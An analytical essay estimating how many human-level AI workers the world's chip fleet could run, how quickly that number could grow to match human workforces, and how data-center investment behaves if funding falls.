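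Epoch AI estimated the daily tokens in two ways. The first divides the 10^25 FLOP a day by the FLOP needed per token. A model does about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters, which would mean 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token and between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second method starts from ChatGPT usage, which Epoch AI projected from earlier counts at about 4 billion messages a day for September 2025. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter for other companies that use the models through their own software, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Its median estimate from both methods combined is 19 trillion.

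A human workday is harder to express in tokens. Epoch AI used an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute. A token is about three quarters of a word, so eight hours of thinking come to about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers.

But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token's worth of human thought, so Epoch AI also used tests by METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI can complete and how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, 3 to 33 times as many as the thinking-speed method assumes.

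| Tokens per working day | AI workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of human thought) | 80 million |
| 800,000 (METR's tasks, low) | 24 million |
| 8 million (METR's tasks, high) | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined median estimate is that the fleet could run 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. At the median, each worker needs 0.07 H100-equivalents, so one H100 would do the work of about 14 people. Each worker needs 1.2 H100-equivalents at the low end of the interval and less than 0.002 at the high end.

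Epoch AI says the brain-based figure from the same chips is about 500 times smaller, but its own numbers, 7 million and 100,000, differ by a factor of 70. The brain-based figure also counts brains that work around the clock, while the 7 million are people who work eight hours a day. In eight-hour days, the brains would do the work of about 350,000 people, which reduces the difference to a factor of 20.

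The remaining difference exists because GPT-5 uses hundreds of times less compute than the estimate for the brain. To produce words at the speed of human thought, or 8 tokens a second, it needs about 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second. If human-level work requires larger models or much more text per task, compute per worker will rise from the token-based figure towards the brain-based one.

### What the seven million could not do

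Epoch AI's figure of 7 million measures how much work GPT-5 could do on tasks it was already able to complete. It doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs in 2025 contained many tasks GPT-5 couldn't complete however long it ran. Even a company with an unlimited supply of GPT-5 would have needed people for those tasks.

Harder tasks would probably take more tokens per hour of human work than the ones GPT-5 could do, so the estimate is probably too high for a model that can do everything. Running more copies doesn't make up for a lack of ability. A commenter on the overhang post said that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 working together had so far not equalled a much later model. He expected a large group of AI workers to resemble a human organisation, which can do more work at once than one person but isn't much smarter.

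Another problem is that generating a token costs far more than rereading one. When an AI agent works through a programming task, most of the tokens it processes are text it rereads at each step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that with the Chinese model Kimi K3, text the model had already read and stored made up 90 to 94 percent of tokens, and the model's own output made up only 2.5 to 3.6 percent. Output still accounted for at least half of the cost.

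Company announcements usually count input and output tokens together. Google, for example, processes 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, or 46 trillion a day. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that would be 190 million workers. If only 3 percent of the tokens were output, and each worker needed 0.8 to 8 million output tokens per working day, the same traffic would equal between 170,000 and 1.7 million workers. Much of Google's traffic isn't agents writing software, so 3 percent may be too low. But the possible error is so large that the number of chips is a better starting point than the number of tokens.

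### Estimates from prices and memory

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, estimates compute per worker from the cost of AI work. It uses a METR study in which about $80 of AI use did roughly 13 hours of human work, or about $6 per hour of work. At Amazon's prices, $6 bought half an hour on an H100, so each H100 could do the work of two people. The 4 million H100-equivalents Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could therefore do the work of 8 million people at once, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide.

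Half an H100-hour per hour of work comes to 0.17 H100-equivalents per full-time worker, since the chip can run around the clock. This figure depends on the rental price of an H100. At $2.50 an hour, $6 buys 2.4 H100-hours, which raises the compute per worker to 0.8 H100-equivalents. But the $6 includes the AI developer's profit, so the work used less compute than $6 could have bought.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, estimates that the world's chips could support 6.8 million workers. It assumes that each worker generates 100 tokens a second and that eight H200 chips, a version of the H100 with more memory, can serve 15 workers. That is again about half a chip per copy. The agreement is only weak support, because the post gives few sources for its inputs and counts 6 million chips, fewer than half the number Epoch AI thinks were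 running at the time.

*Counting AGIs* tried to account for larger models. It estimated that an H100 could produce 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, and that a 2030 model would have about 100 times as many parameters, which would cut the rate to 2.56 tokens a second. A person types about 1.2 tokens a second, and the essay's highest estimate for human thought and speech is 13.3. To match these rates, each copy would need between 0.5 and 5 H100-equivalents, or 0.15 to 1.7 per full-time worker.

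Jason Li of Epoch AI published a newer estimate in October 2026, based on the memory that comes with AI chips. As Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises it, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use frontier models, and billions if they use efficient open models. At the present trend, sales would reach 125 million H100-equivalents by then, so each frontier agent would take up 0.7 to 3.8 of them. If an agent works at a person's pace without stopping, the compute per worker is 0.2 to 1.3 H100-equivalents.

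That is 3 to 18 times as much as in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Agents on long tasks use more memory than short chats because their records of the text so far are longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that, if trends continue, there will soon be a shortage of computing power for this kind of work in particular. Li's estimate is probably closer to what a human-level AI worker would need, since the worker's tasks would also be long.

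### The cost of thinking longer

All these estimates could be far too optimistic if developers reach human level by letting a model think much longer about each task. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, made this objection in the research group Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways to improve a model, measured in powers of ten:

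**effective gain = gain in training compute + 0.7 × gain in inference compute**

By this rule, a model that uses 100 times as much inference per task performs like one with a training run 25 times larger. A developer whose largest training run is 25 times too small could reach the threshold early by using 100 times as much inference on every task, but it could then run only 1 percent as many copies as if it had reached the same ability through training. In a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, governments could see them demonstrated before they had much effect on the economy.

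Davidson also considered the possibility that the AI workforce will at first be smaller than the human one "because it's so compute-expensive to run", as quoted in *Counting AGIs*.

Ord later looked for evidence in the cost of actual agents. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a METR chart that compares the cost of running each model with the length of the tasks it could complete half the time. Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, and compared this with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Each model's hourly cost was lowest on tasks well below its limit and rose steeply as tasks approached that limit.

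The dollar figures below are Ord's. The last column converts them into chips at a rent of $2.50 per chip per hour. Its upper figures assume that the whole price goes to computing, and its lower figures assume that the seller earns $6.80 for each dollar it spends on computing, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

| Model and task | Price per hour of human work | H100-equivalents per full-time worker |
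|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.01–0.05 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.3–1.7 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 2–16 |
| o3, tasks of an hour and a half | $350 | 7–47 |

GPT-5 thus cost nine times as much per hour of work on tasks less than three times as long. Epoch AI had put an hour of GPT-5's work at $1 to $10, so the 7 million workers it estimated are doing fairly easy tasks. Ord concluded that the longest tasks AI can do will increasingly be too expensive to give it, and that actual use will fall further behind the published trend.

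Ord urged caution about these figures because METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models severalfold, the chart covers only a few models, and METR often let a model keep running after it had stopped improving. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier. The claim that costs rise near a model's limit is more reliable than any particular price, because every model's curve shows the rise.

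It applies fully when AI first reaches human level. The first model that can do a job as well as a person will, by definition, be working at its limit on the hardest parts of that job, and its developer will have strong reason to spend heavily on computing to be first.

But most jobs consist largely of easier parts. Ord noted that a model can use 1,000 times as much computing on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, and a developer can also hand routine work to a smaller model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that, on the same set of data tasks, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $8.46 per task at list prices, about 150 times the $0.055 for one using the Chinese model GLM. The cheaper agent isn't necessarily as good, but if it could do 90 percent of a job well enough and the expensive agent did the rest, the whole job would cost about a tenth as much as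 using the expensive agent throughout.

A company can't always tell in advance which parts are easy. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the number of tokens an agent uses varies greatly between programming problems and between repeated attempts at the same problem.

### How fast a fixed ability becomes cheaper

AI workers that start out expensive may not stay that way. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a response to Ord, accepts that new abilities often require more computing per task but disputes that the burden lasts. Developers can reduce it by training a small model to imitate a large one, teaching models to reason in fewer words, and improving both the chips and the software that runs on them.

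The reply gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running entire benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rather than the price of single tokens. This matters because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates how prices change when quality stays the same, using a price index like those economists use for computers or cars.

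| What became cheaper | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A token at equal performance, according to Epoch AI | April 2023 to March 2025 | more than 10 times in two years |
| A score of 27 percent on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI | April to December 2025 | about 5 times a year |
| A given benchmark score, best-value models, according to *The Price of Progress* | up to 2025 | 5–10 times a year |
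| The same, all models | up to 2025 | roughly 3–5 times a year |
| A token of equal quality, according to *The Price of Intelligence* | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.6 times a year |
| A completed task of equal quality, from the same index | January to July 2026 | no fall |

The rates differ partly because the studies track different models. Epoch AI and Gundlach's group look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which improves faster than the average model on sale. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also do unusually well on benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that they can be brittle in other uses, and that models below a certain size probably can't handle general work. So 5 to 10 times a year is an optimistic rate for an AI that must do an entire job reliably.

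The price of a completed task did not fall in 2026, which suggests that AI workers may not become cheap quickly. But the data cover only seven months, and compute per task may have fallen while chip rents and profits kept the price up. Rents were rising in early 2026, and developers with more customers than they could serve had little need to cut prices. A reasonable estimate is that compute per worker falls by a factor of 2 to 10 a year, with a middle value of perhaps around 4.

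Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about whether training will reduce the amount of inference that models need. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that 100 times more inference improves a model as much as 10,000 times more *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If that is right, developers will keep using more inference to gain new abilities. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* reports that Ord thinks most of the recent gains in reasoning came this way. Epoch AI replied that the charts contain few data points and have no numbers on one axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. The estimate of 10,000 is therefore too uncertain to use in a forecast.

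Both arguments can be right. The cost of what models can already do falls quickly, and developers spend the savings on new abilities. The March 2026 post on digital employees predicts this for 2026 and 2027, with the cost of a worker staying flat while its abilities grow. The first human-level workers could therefore be expensive even after years of falling costs, and become cheap only later.

### Cheap, middling and expensive workers

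The evidence supports three values for compute per worker:

- **Cheap, 0.07 H100-equivalents.** This is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 on tasks it could already do. At $2.50 an hour, the chips for an hour of work cost about 50 cents.
- **Middling, 1 H100-equivalent.** This lies close to the brain-based estimate and within the ranges from Li's memory estimate, *Counting AGIs* and GPT-5's 45-minute tasks. An hour of work costs $7.50.
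- **Expensive, 20 H100-equivalents.** This is somewhat above the upper estimate for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. An hour of work costs $150, more than Ord's human engineer.

The table combines them with the fleet at the end of 2026. In each cell, the lower number is for one developer with 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and the higher one is for five laboratories with 12.6 million.

| AI workers | Number the fleet could run | Compared with 10,000 laboratory staff | Compared with 135 million US workers | Compared with 2 billion workers worldwide |
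|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 51–180 million | 5,100–18,000 times | 38–133% | 2.6–9% |
| Middling | 3.6–12.6 million | 360–1,260 times | 2.7–9% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Expensive | 180,000–630,000 | 18–63 times | 0.1–0.5% | 0.01–0.03% |

The fleet would be large enough for AI research in every row of the table. One developer could run as many AI workers as the laboratories' combined staff unless each worker needed more than 360 H100-equivalents, or about $2,700 for an hour of work. Ord's hundredfold increase, applied to the middling case, would still leave 36,000 workers, but the thousandfold increase that *Counting AGIs* also considers would leave only 3,600. At the expensive rate, 10,000 AI researchers would take 200,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $4.4 billion a year to run. A leading developer could afford that even if no ordinary employer would pay $150 an hour for the same workers.

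AI workers could match the American workforce in number only if each one needs little compute and several laboratories have them. All five laboratories together would need to run at least 11 AI workers on each H100-equivalent. To match the world's workforce, they would need to run about 160 on each, which is near the most favourable end of Epoch AI's interval.

Some forecasters expect workers to need that little compute. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. If the company had a fifth of the 100 million H100-equivalents in that scenario, each worker would need about 0.008 H100-equivalents, a ninth of the low estimate. The forecast assumes that algorithms improve greatly during 2027, with help from the AI workers.

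The middling row is the best single guess for a model that can do most office work, but the first model to reach that threshold is more likely to fall in the expensive row than the cheap one, because it would be working at its limit, on long tasks, for a developer in a hurry. If compute per worker then fell fourfold a year, it would take a little over two years to get from the expensive row to the middling row, and about two more to get to the cheap row. If models reach the threshold later, the fleet will be larger when they do. On the present trend, every number of workers in the table would be about six times higher at the end of 2028.

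## How long it would take to close the remaining gap

If data centers can't run as many AI workers as people want when human-level AI arrives, companies can add chips, and engineers can reduce the compute each worker needs. Both tend to multiply the number of workers by a fairly steady factor each year, so the time needed to close the gap is simple to calculate.

### The lag formula

Suppose the fleet can run N₀ AI workers at the threshold and the target is N. The fleet grows at a continuous rate g, and compute per worker falls at a continuous rate e. (A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a fleet that triples every year has g = ln 3, or about 1.10.) If the takeover share stays the same, the number of workers after t years is

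N₀ × exp((g + e) × t).

Setting this equal to N and solving for t gives

**deployment lag = ln(N ÷ N₀) ÷ (g + e).**

The lag is zero if N₀ is at least N.

Suppose a fleet can run 7 million workers, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI's chips in 2025, and the target is 100 million. The number of workers has to grow by a factor of 14.3, and ln 14.3 is 2.66. If the fleet triples and compute per worker halves every year, g + e is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, and the lag is 2.66 / 1.79 = 1.5 years. If the fleet grows by only 30 percent a year and compute per worker still halves, g falls to 0.26 and the lag is 2.8 years.

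The lag depends on the logarithm of the starting number, so large errors in that number cause fairly small errors in the lag. The top of Epoch AI's interval for the 7 million is 750 times the bottom. At the faster growth rate, the lag is 3.1 years if the starting number is at the bottom of that interval and zero if it is at the top.

### The lag from the fleet of late 2026

Real growth rates give a similar result. Epoch AI's trend for chip sales implies that the fleet grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Growth at one large supplier was still speeding up in late 2026. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

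The rate at which compute per worker falls is much less certain. Most of the evidence comes from falling prices, which have fallen partly because chips have become cheaper. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of an AI worker without reducing the number of H100-equivalents it needs, so price data overstate e. The table therefore shows the lag if compute per worker falls fourfold each year, the middle of the plausible range, and if it only halves each year. It assumes that human-level AI arrives at the end of 2026 and that five laboratories run it on 12.6 million H100-equivalents.

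| Workers at the threshold | Lag to 135 million, fourfold fall | Lag to 135 million, halving | Lag to 2 billion, fourfold fall | Lag to 2 billion, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive: 630,000 | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Middling: 12.6 million | 1.0 year | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| Cheap: 180 million | none | none | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |

With the fourfold fall, the number of workers grows tenfold a year, so each factor of ten in the gap takes one year to close. In most of these cases, a single developer with 3.6 million H100-equivalents would need about half a year longer than the five laboratories.

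The lag also depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it needs the same compute per worker whenever it arrives, each year of delay makes the fleet 2.5 times larger on the first day. At tenfold annual growth, that shortens the lag by 0.4 years, so AI workers match the American workforce 0.6 years later for each year that human-level AI is delayed.

### Building before or after the threshold

If companies invest in anticipation of human-level AI, much of the fleet will already exist on the day it arrives. Suppose that without this early investment they would have only a tenth as many chips, enough for 700,000 workers instead of 7 million. On the present trend, the world would have had that many chips about two and a half years earlier. At the faster growth rate, growing tenfold would take ln 10 ÷ 1.79, or 1.3 years.

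If no construction is under way, the fleet also stands still for one lead time. This adds somewhat less than the lead time itself to the lag, because engineers keep improving the software while the builders work. If the lead time is L years, the extra lag is

L × g ÷ (g + e),

as long as better software alone doesn't reach the target first. A two-year lead time adds 1.2 years in the faster case. It would add the full two years only if compute per worker stayed the same.

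| Lag from the threshold to 100 million workers | Fleet triples each year | Fleet grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory: chips for 7 million workers | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Reactive: a tenth of the chips, construction under way | 2.8 years | 5.2 years |
| Reactive: a tenth of the chips, two-year lead time | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |

The comparison favors reactive investment because it assumes that the small fleet can grow as fast as the large one. A world that had bought a tenth as many chips would also have fewer chip factories. Proof of human-level AI would make investors willing to pay for faster growth, but with fewer factories, it might be hard to build chips faster at any price.

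### Davidson's model

The formula takes N₀ and g as given. Several published models calculate them, each with its own assumption about what makes people invest.

In his takeoff model, Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" to what AI is worth, and investment speeds up, once AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. World spending on AI computing then doubles about every three years. Spending on chip research grows by 17 percent a year, up from 4 percent, and spending on software research grows by 25 percent, up from 20 percent. He based these rates partly on past research spending and wartime growth in munitions production. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model doesn't include incentives to invest.

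After the wake-up, the share of the world's AI computing that goes to the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. AI that does software research can use up to about 20 percent of the world's computing. The computing left after research and training goes to producing ordinary goods and services.

Davidson's test for automation requires enough running copies of the AI, so his results could show a lag between training and deployment, but they hardly ever do. His best guess is that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. A working year of 2,000 hours then takes 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the training run uses as much computing as 14 trillion working years. Davidson calculates that the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time it trained one. He expects developers to use this abundant computing to reach full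 automation early, by letting a less well-trained model think for longer.

If training takes 10^28 FLOP and running each AGI takes the same computing as before, the 14 trillion working years shrink to 140,000. Davidson says that with training runs below about 10^28 FLOP, there might not be enough AGIs to speed up research much. The largest training runs of 2026 are close to that size. A run of 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to between 5 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^28 in 2020 terms, depending on whether software has doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, his cautious assumption, or every year. His finding that computing for running AI is rarely scarce is therefore weak evidence about human-level AI that arrives in the next few years.

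Davidson's investment assumptions also look too low. Investment that doubles every three years grows by 26 percent a year, less than half the recent growth rate of the hyperscalers' capital spending. He also expected computing power per dollar to double about every three years at first, so the total computing power of the chips bought each year in his model starts out growing by about 60 percent a year. The actual growth rate is 150 percent a year.

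### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) assumes foresight instead of the wake-up. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, chip research, software research and other capital. The planner aims to maximize consumption over time, giving less weight to later years, and knows in advance how much computing each further step of automation will take. Because chips pay off later, the planner buys them before the AI that will use them exists.

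The planner also chooses how to divide computing power between training AI, which lets it do more kinds of tasks, and running it, which puts more "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do.

Harder tasks need more computing per worker, and they need more still if the largest training run is too small for them. The shortfall in training size, raised to a power between 1 and 2, multiplies the computing needed. If the power is 2, a task that calls for a training run ten times larger takes 100 times as much computing per worker, and this penalty disappears once developers complete the larger run. The penalty gives a rough check on e. Davidson expects the effective size of training runs to grow about tenfold every two years without help from AI. For tasks beyond the present training run, computing per worker would then fall by a factor of 3 to 10 each year until the shortfall was gone. That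 lies within the range of 2 to 10 that price data suggest, though the penalty is an assumption based on a few techniques.

In *GATE*, the growth of usable computing is

**growth in software efficiency + new chips as a share of the fleet − 30 percent for old chips lost.**

The last two terms together are g. For a fleet to grow by 30 percent a year, companies would have to buy chips at a yearly rate of 56 percent of the fleet, and more than half of those chips would replace old ones. The 30 percent depreciation rate is probably too high for measuring a deployment lag, because it includes obsolescence, and an obsolete chip can still run an AI worker if it has power.

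Fast expansion also costs more. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and the total cost of new chips rises faster than the square of the rate at which the planner adds them. Suppose, for illustration, that it rises roughly with the cube of that rate, and that costs start to climb noticeably when the fleet doubles within a year. A planner who adds 40 million H100-equivalents in a year then pays 2.3 times the ordinary price for each if the fleet already has 40 million, and 44 times if it has only 4 million. On these assumptions, reactive investors couldn't simply buy in one year what others had built up over several.

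The model tracks how many tasks AI has automated and how the planner allocates computing power, but its results don't include a deployment lag. Any lag would be short because the model assumes the planner always foresees demand.

An optional setting removes the planner's perfect foresight. The planner then considers several possible paths for automation, which are identical up to some point. One continues to full automation, while the others level off before it. The planner can tell which path it is on only by training a model large enough to pass the point where they separate. Until then, it invests less, or later, because AI might level off. Of the three models, this version comes closest to reactive investment, though the planner still builds something in case full automation arrives.

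### How far ahead companies really look

When Epoch AI ran the model, the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output. The four hyperscalers' entire capital spending that year was about $410 billion, a sixtieth as much.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the world could be investing far too little. It could equally show that the planner represents a company poorly. The planner doesn't lose customers to a rival, counts every benefit to consumers as a return on the investment, and can't go bankrupt, which is a risk Amodei had to plan for. *GATE* is also an early version and may leave out real obstacles. For example, it doesn't represent the supply of electricity separately.

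A fleet sixty times larger would save about 2.3 years at the faster growth rate. The planner's foresight would save at most that much time compared with what companies do, because sixty times the money would buy far less than sixty times the chips.

Companies are not purely reactive investors, although they are building most of the capacity for 2026 and 2027 to serve customers of present models. On the day human-level AI arrives, that capacity will be almost as useful as if it had been built for it, because chips bought for chatbots can also run AI workers. Companies will probably start closing the gap with a fleet on the present trend, and the extra chips they order then will arrive one lead time later.

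### AI 2027's compute forecast

Romeo Dean, who made the compute forecast for AI 2027, based it on how many chips factories could produce rather than on how much investors would spend. He expected the computing power of a given area of chip to grow 1.35 times a year and the area produced to grow 1.65 times, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. Production is limited by advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of fast memory. Dean thought the capacity for both could double every year, but that increasingly difficult designs would offset part of the gain.

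The number of chips and their cost then determine spending. He projected that spending on AI data centers would be $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and assumed that AI companies' growing revenue would justify it.

Dean's early numbers have held up well. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported more than 15 million, and Epoch AI's later estimate is 20 million. Dean also expected the leading developers' share to grow. He estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined 11 percent at the end of 2024. A year later, they had nearly a fifth of all the computing power sold, according to Epoch AI.

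This growing share lets a single developer close the gap sooner. In the forecast, the leading company's share of the fleet grows by a factor of 1.5 a year while the fleet grows by a factor of 2.25, so the company's computing power grows by a factor of 3.4. In the lag formula, the growth of the share would be a third term beside g and e. The share can't grow forever, because no company can have more than the whole fleet, but Dean's leading company has only 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2027.

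By then, the company uses about 6 percent of its chips to run AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent to generate training data. The remaining 40 percent or so go to training runs and outside customers. The million fast-thinking copies running on the 6 percent do as much work as 150 million full-time workers. If the company's other chips could run copies equally well, all its chips together could do the work of 2 billion or more full-time workers.

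The forecast doesn't calculate a deployment lag, but on these figures there would be almost none, even at the scale of the world's workforce. Other employers might still have to wait, because the company prefers to use its chips for research. The short lag depends mostly on the scenario's rapid software progress. If each AI worker needed one H100-equivalent, a middling estimate, the fleet alone would support well under 2 billion of them.

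### Restrepo's long run

None of these models shows how fast an economy with human-level AI would grow after the first shortage ends. Restrepo studied that question by dividing work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy or running logistics. If the amount of this work stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay at the same level without holding back growth.

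Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, that part would stay fixed while computing expanded the rest, and shifting some computing to it would raise output. When all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

**Y = A × (Q + the computing needed to replace all human workers),**

where Q is the economy's computing power and A is the output from one unit of it. Human labor adds a fixed amount and Q keeps growing, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power. If supplementary work stays with people, the same growth rate still holds.

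In Restrepo's model, the computing needed for each kind of work falls to a final value and stays there. In the lag formula, e would then be zero, and only growth of the fleet would close the gap. The illustrative gap from 7 million to 100 million workers would take 2.4 years to close if the fleet tripled each year, and 10 years if it grew by 30 percent a year. A short lag therefore depends heavily on software that keeps improving.

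The long run may also be years away. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the 36 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2026 can do 3.6 × 10^22. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP per second, so the brains of 2 billion workers do between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^27. If AI needed as much computing as a brain and the fleet grew 2.5-fold each year, computing would take about 7 to 12 years to contribute as much as those workers. Until then, output would grow more slowly than the fleet.

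### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the rates g and e are constant. If they change, the gap closes when g + e, added up over the years, reaches ln(N ÷ N₀). Several things could change these rates a lot.

**Supply limits.** Dean forecasts that packaging and memory will limit chip production through 2027. After that, he expects a shortage of *wafers*, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to slow the growth in chip area from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. If chips keep improving at the same rate as before, computing power would then grow 1.7 times a year, and the illustrative lag would lengthen from 1.5 years to 2.2.

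Factories that can't expand at all would have a larger effect. If yearly purchases stayed equal to the size of the fleet on the first day, and 30 percent of chips wore out each year, the fleet could never exceed 3.3 times its original size. Better software would have to close the rest of the gap, and the lag would be a little over two and a half years. Physical limits to computing don't matter on this timescale. *GATE* puts the ceiling at more than 100 million times the fleet of late 2026, based on how much heat the Earth can get rid of.

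Counting AI workers with a single number treats all work as the same. If AI can do accounting but not nursing, adding AI workers can supply more accountants than anyone needs but no nurses. Davidson estimates that automating half of all tasks would double output as people moved to the other half. An unlimited number of AI workers could then raise output another fourfold, to eight times the original level. Beyond that, more chips would add nothing until AI learned the remaining tasks. Buildings and machines can also run short. Davidson guesses that even unlimited AGIs could raise world output only about sixfold without additional equipment. The deployment lag may therefore end well before AI has its full effect on the economy.

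**AI workers who improve AI.** The fleet can already run more AI researchers than the leading laboratories employ, so they could start raising e on the first day. In Davidson's median results, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.2 years in the last year. At that last rate, the 14-fold gap would close in about nine months without any new chips. He expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. If later doublings were as fast, the gap would close in about four months.

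Davidson also gives reasons this might not happen. Further improvements could be harder to find, and testing them could take large experiments or training runs that last months. AI workers could also improve chips, but new designs take time to manufacture, so this would raise g later than e. In Restrepo's model, when AGI does science, progress continues at a rate set by the growth of computing and doesn't explode.

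Research also takes chips away from other work. If a developer gives half of the chips that could serve employers to AI researchers and their experiments, the number of workers on the first day halves, and the illustrative lag grows by about five months. The researchers make up for this if compute per worker falls by a factor of at least 3.2 a year instead of 2.

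## What happens to chips and construction when investment falls

The fleet of AI chips grows only while somebody pays for new ones. If investors stop paying, companies will cut the projects furthest from completion first. A company can skip a planned order at almost no cost. It can also abandon a half-built site, but it loses the money it has spent there. Chips already running cost so little to operate that somebody will nearly always keep them on, even if their owner goes bankrupt.

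The difference is how much of the cost is *sunk*, meaning the owner can't recover it by stopping. The table uses Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt of IT power and assumes the company pays for chips only when they arrive.

| State of a 1 GW data center | Already spent | Still to pay before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| No orders placed | $0 | $38 billion |
| Building half finished | $6 billion | $32 billion |
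| Building finished, no chips | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Chips running | $38 billion | $0 |

A developer who has put up half the building has paid only 16 percent of the data center's $38 billion cost. Investors who would refuse to start the project at that price would probably also refuse to complete it for the remaining $32 billion, so a half-built site is more like a project that hasn't started than a running data center. The developer could instead spend another $6 billion to finish the building, then wait for a tenant who can pay for chips.

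### When an owner would switch off a chip

An owner does better to run a working chip than to switch it off as long as

**rent > electricity + upkeep.**

The purchase price and the debt don't appear in the rule, because switching off the chip would recover neither.

If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, running it costs about $0.11 an hour. At the end of November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The rent could fall by 96 percent and still pay for the electricity. Even if repairs and staff tripled the running cost, the rent could fall by almost 90 percent and still cover it.

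The owner would be in financial trouble long before that. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter. Operating costs, excluding depreciation and stock compensation, were 38 percent of revenue, and interest was another 23 percent. The table applies those percentages to an H100 that rents for $2.95 today.

| Rent per hour | What the owner could pay |
|---|---|
| Above $1.81 | Operating costs and interest |
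| $1.13 to $1.81 | Operating costs and part of the interest |
| $0.11 to $1.13 | Electricity, but not all other operating costs |
| Below $0.11 | Not even the electricity |

These limits are rough, because CoreWeave rents out many kinds of chips and its long contracts would delay the effect of lower market rents. They also leave out loan repayments, which could cause a default sooner. But across a wide range of rents, a company like CoreWeave would fail while its chips remained worth running. Its lenders could take the chips or sell them to a company with less debt, and the new owner would need to earn back only what it paid.

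Bankruptcy could still interrupt the work. CoreWeave rents many of its buildings, so a lender who took the chips would have to move them or reach an agreement with the landlord. Even then, the effect on worldwide AI capacity would be limited, because CoreWeave had 1.7 GW of active power in September, about 5 percent of the total running.

Owners who are short of power have a reason to replace H100s that still work. Nvidia's newer B200 rents for $9.52 an hour, over three times as much as an H100, but uses only about 1.4 times as much electricity by Epoch AI's figures. Replacing H100s with B200s would therefore more than double the rent from the same power supply. If investment fell, fewer owners could afford the new chips, so old ones would stay in use longer.

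### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

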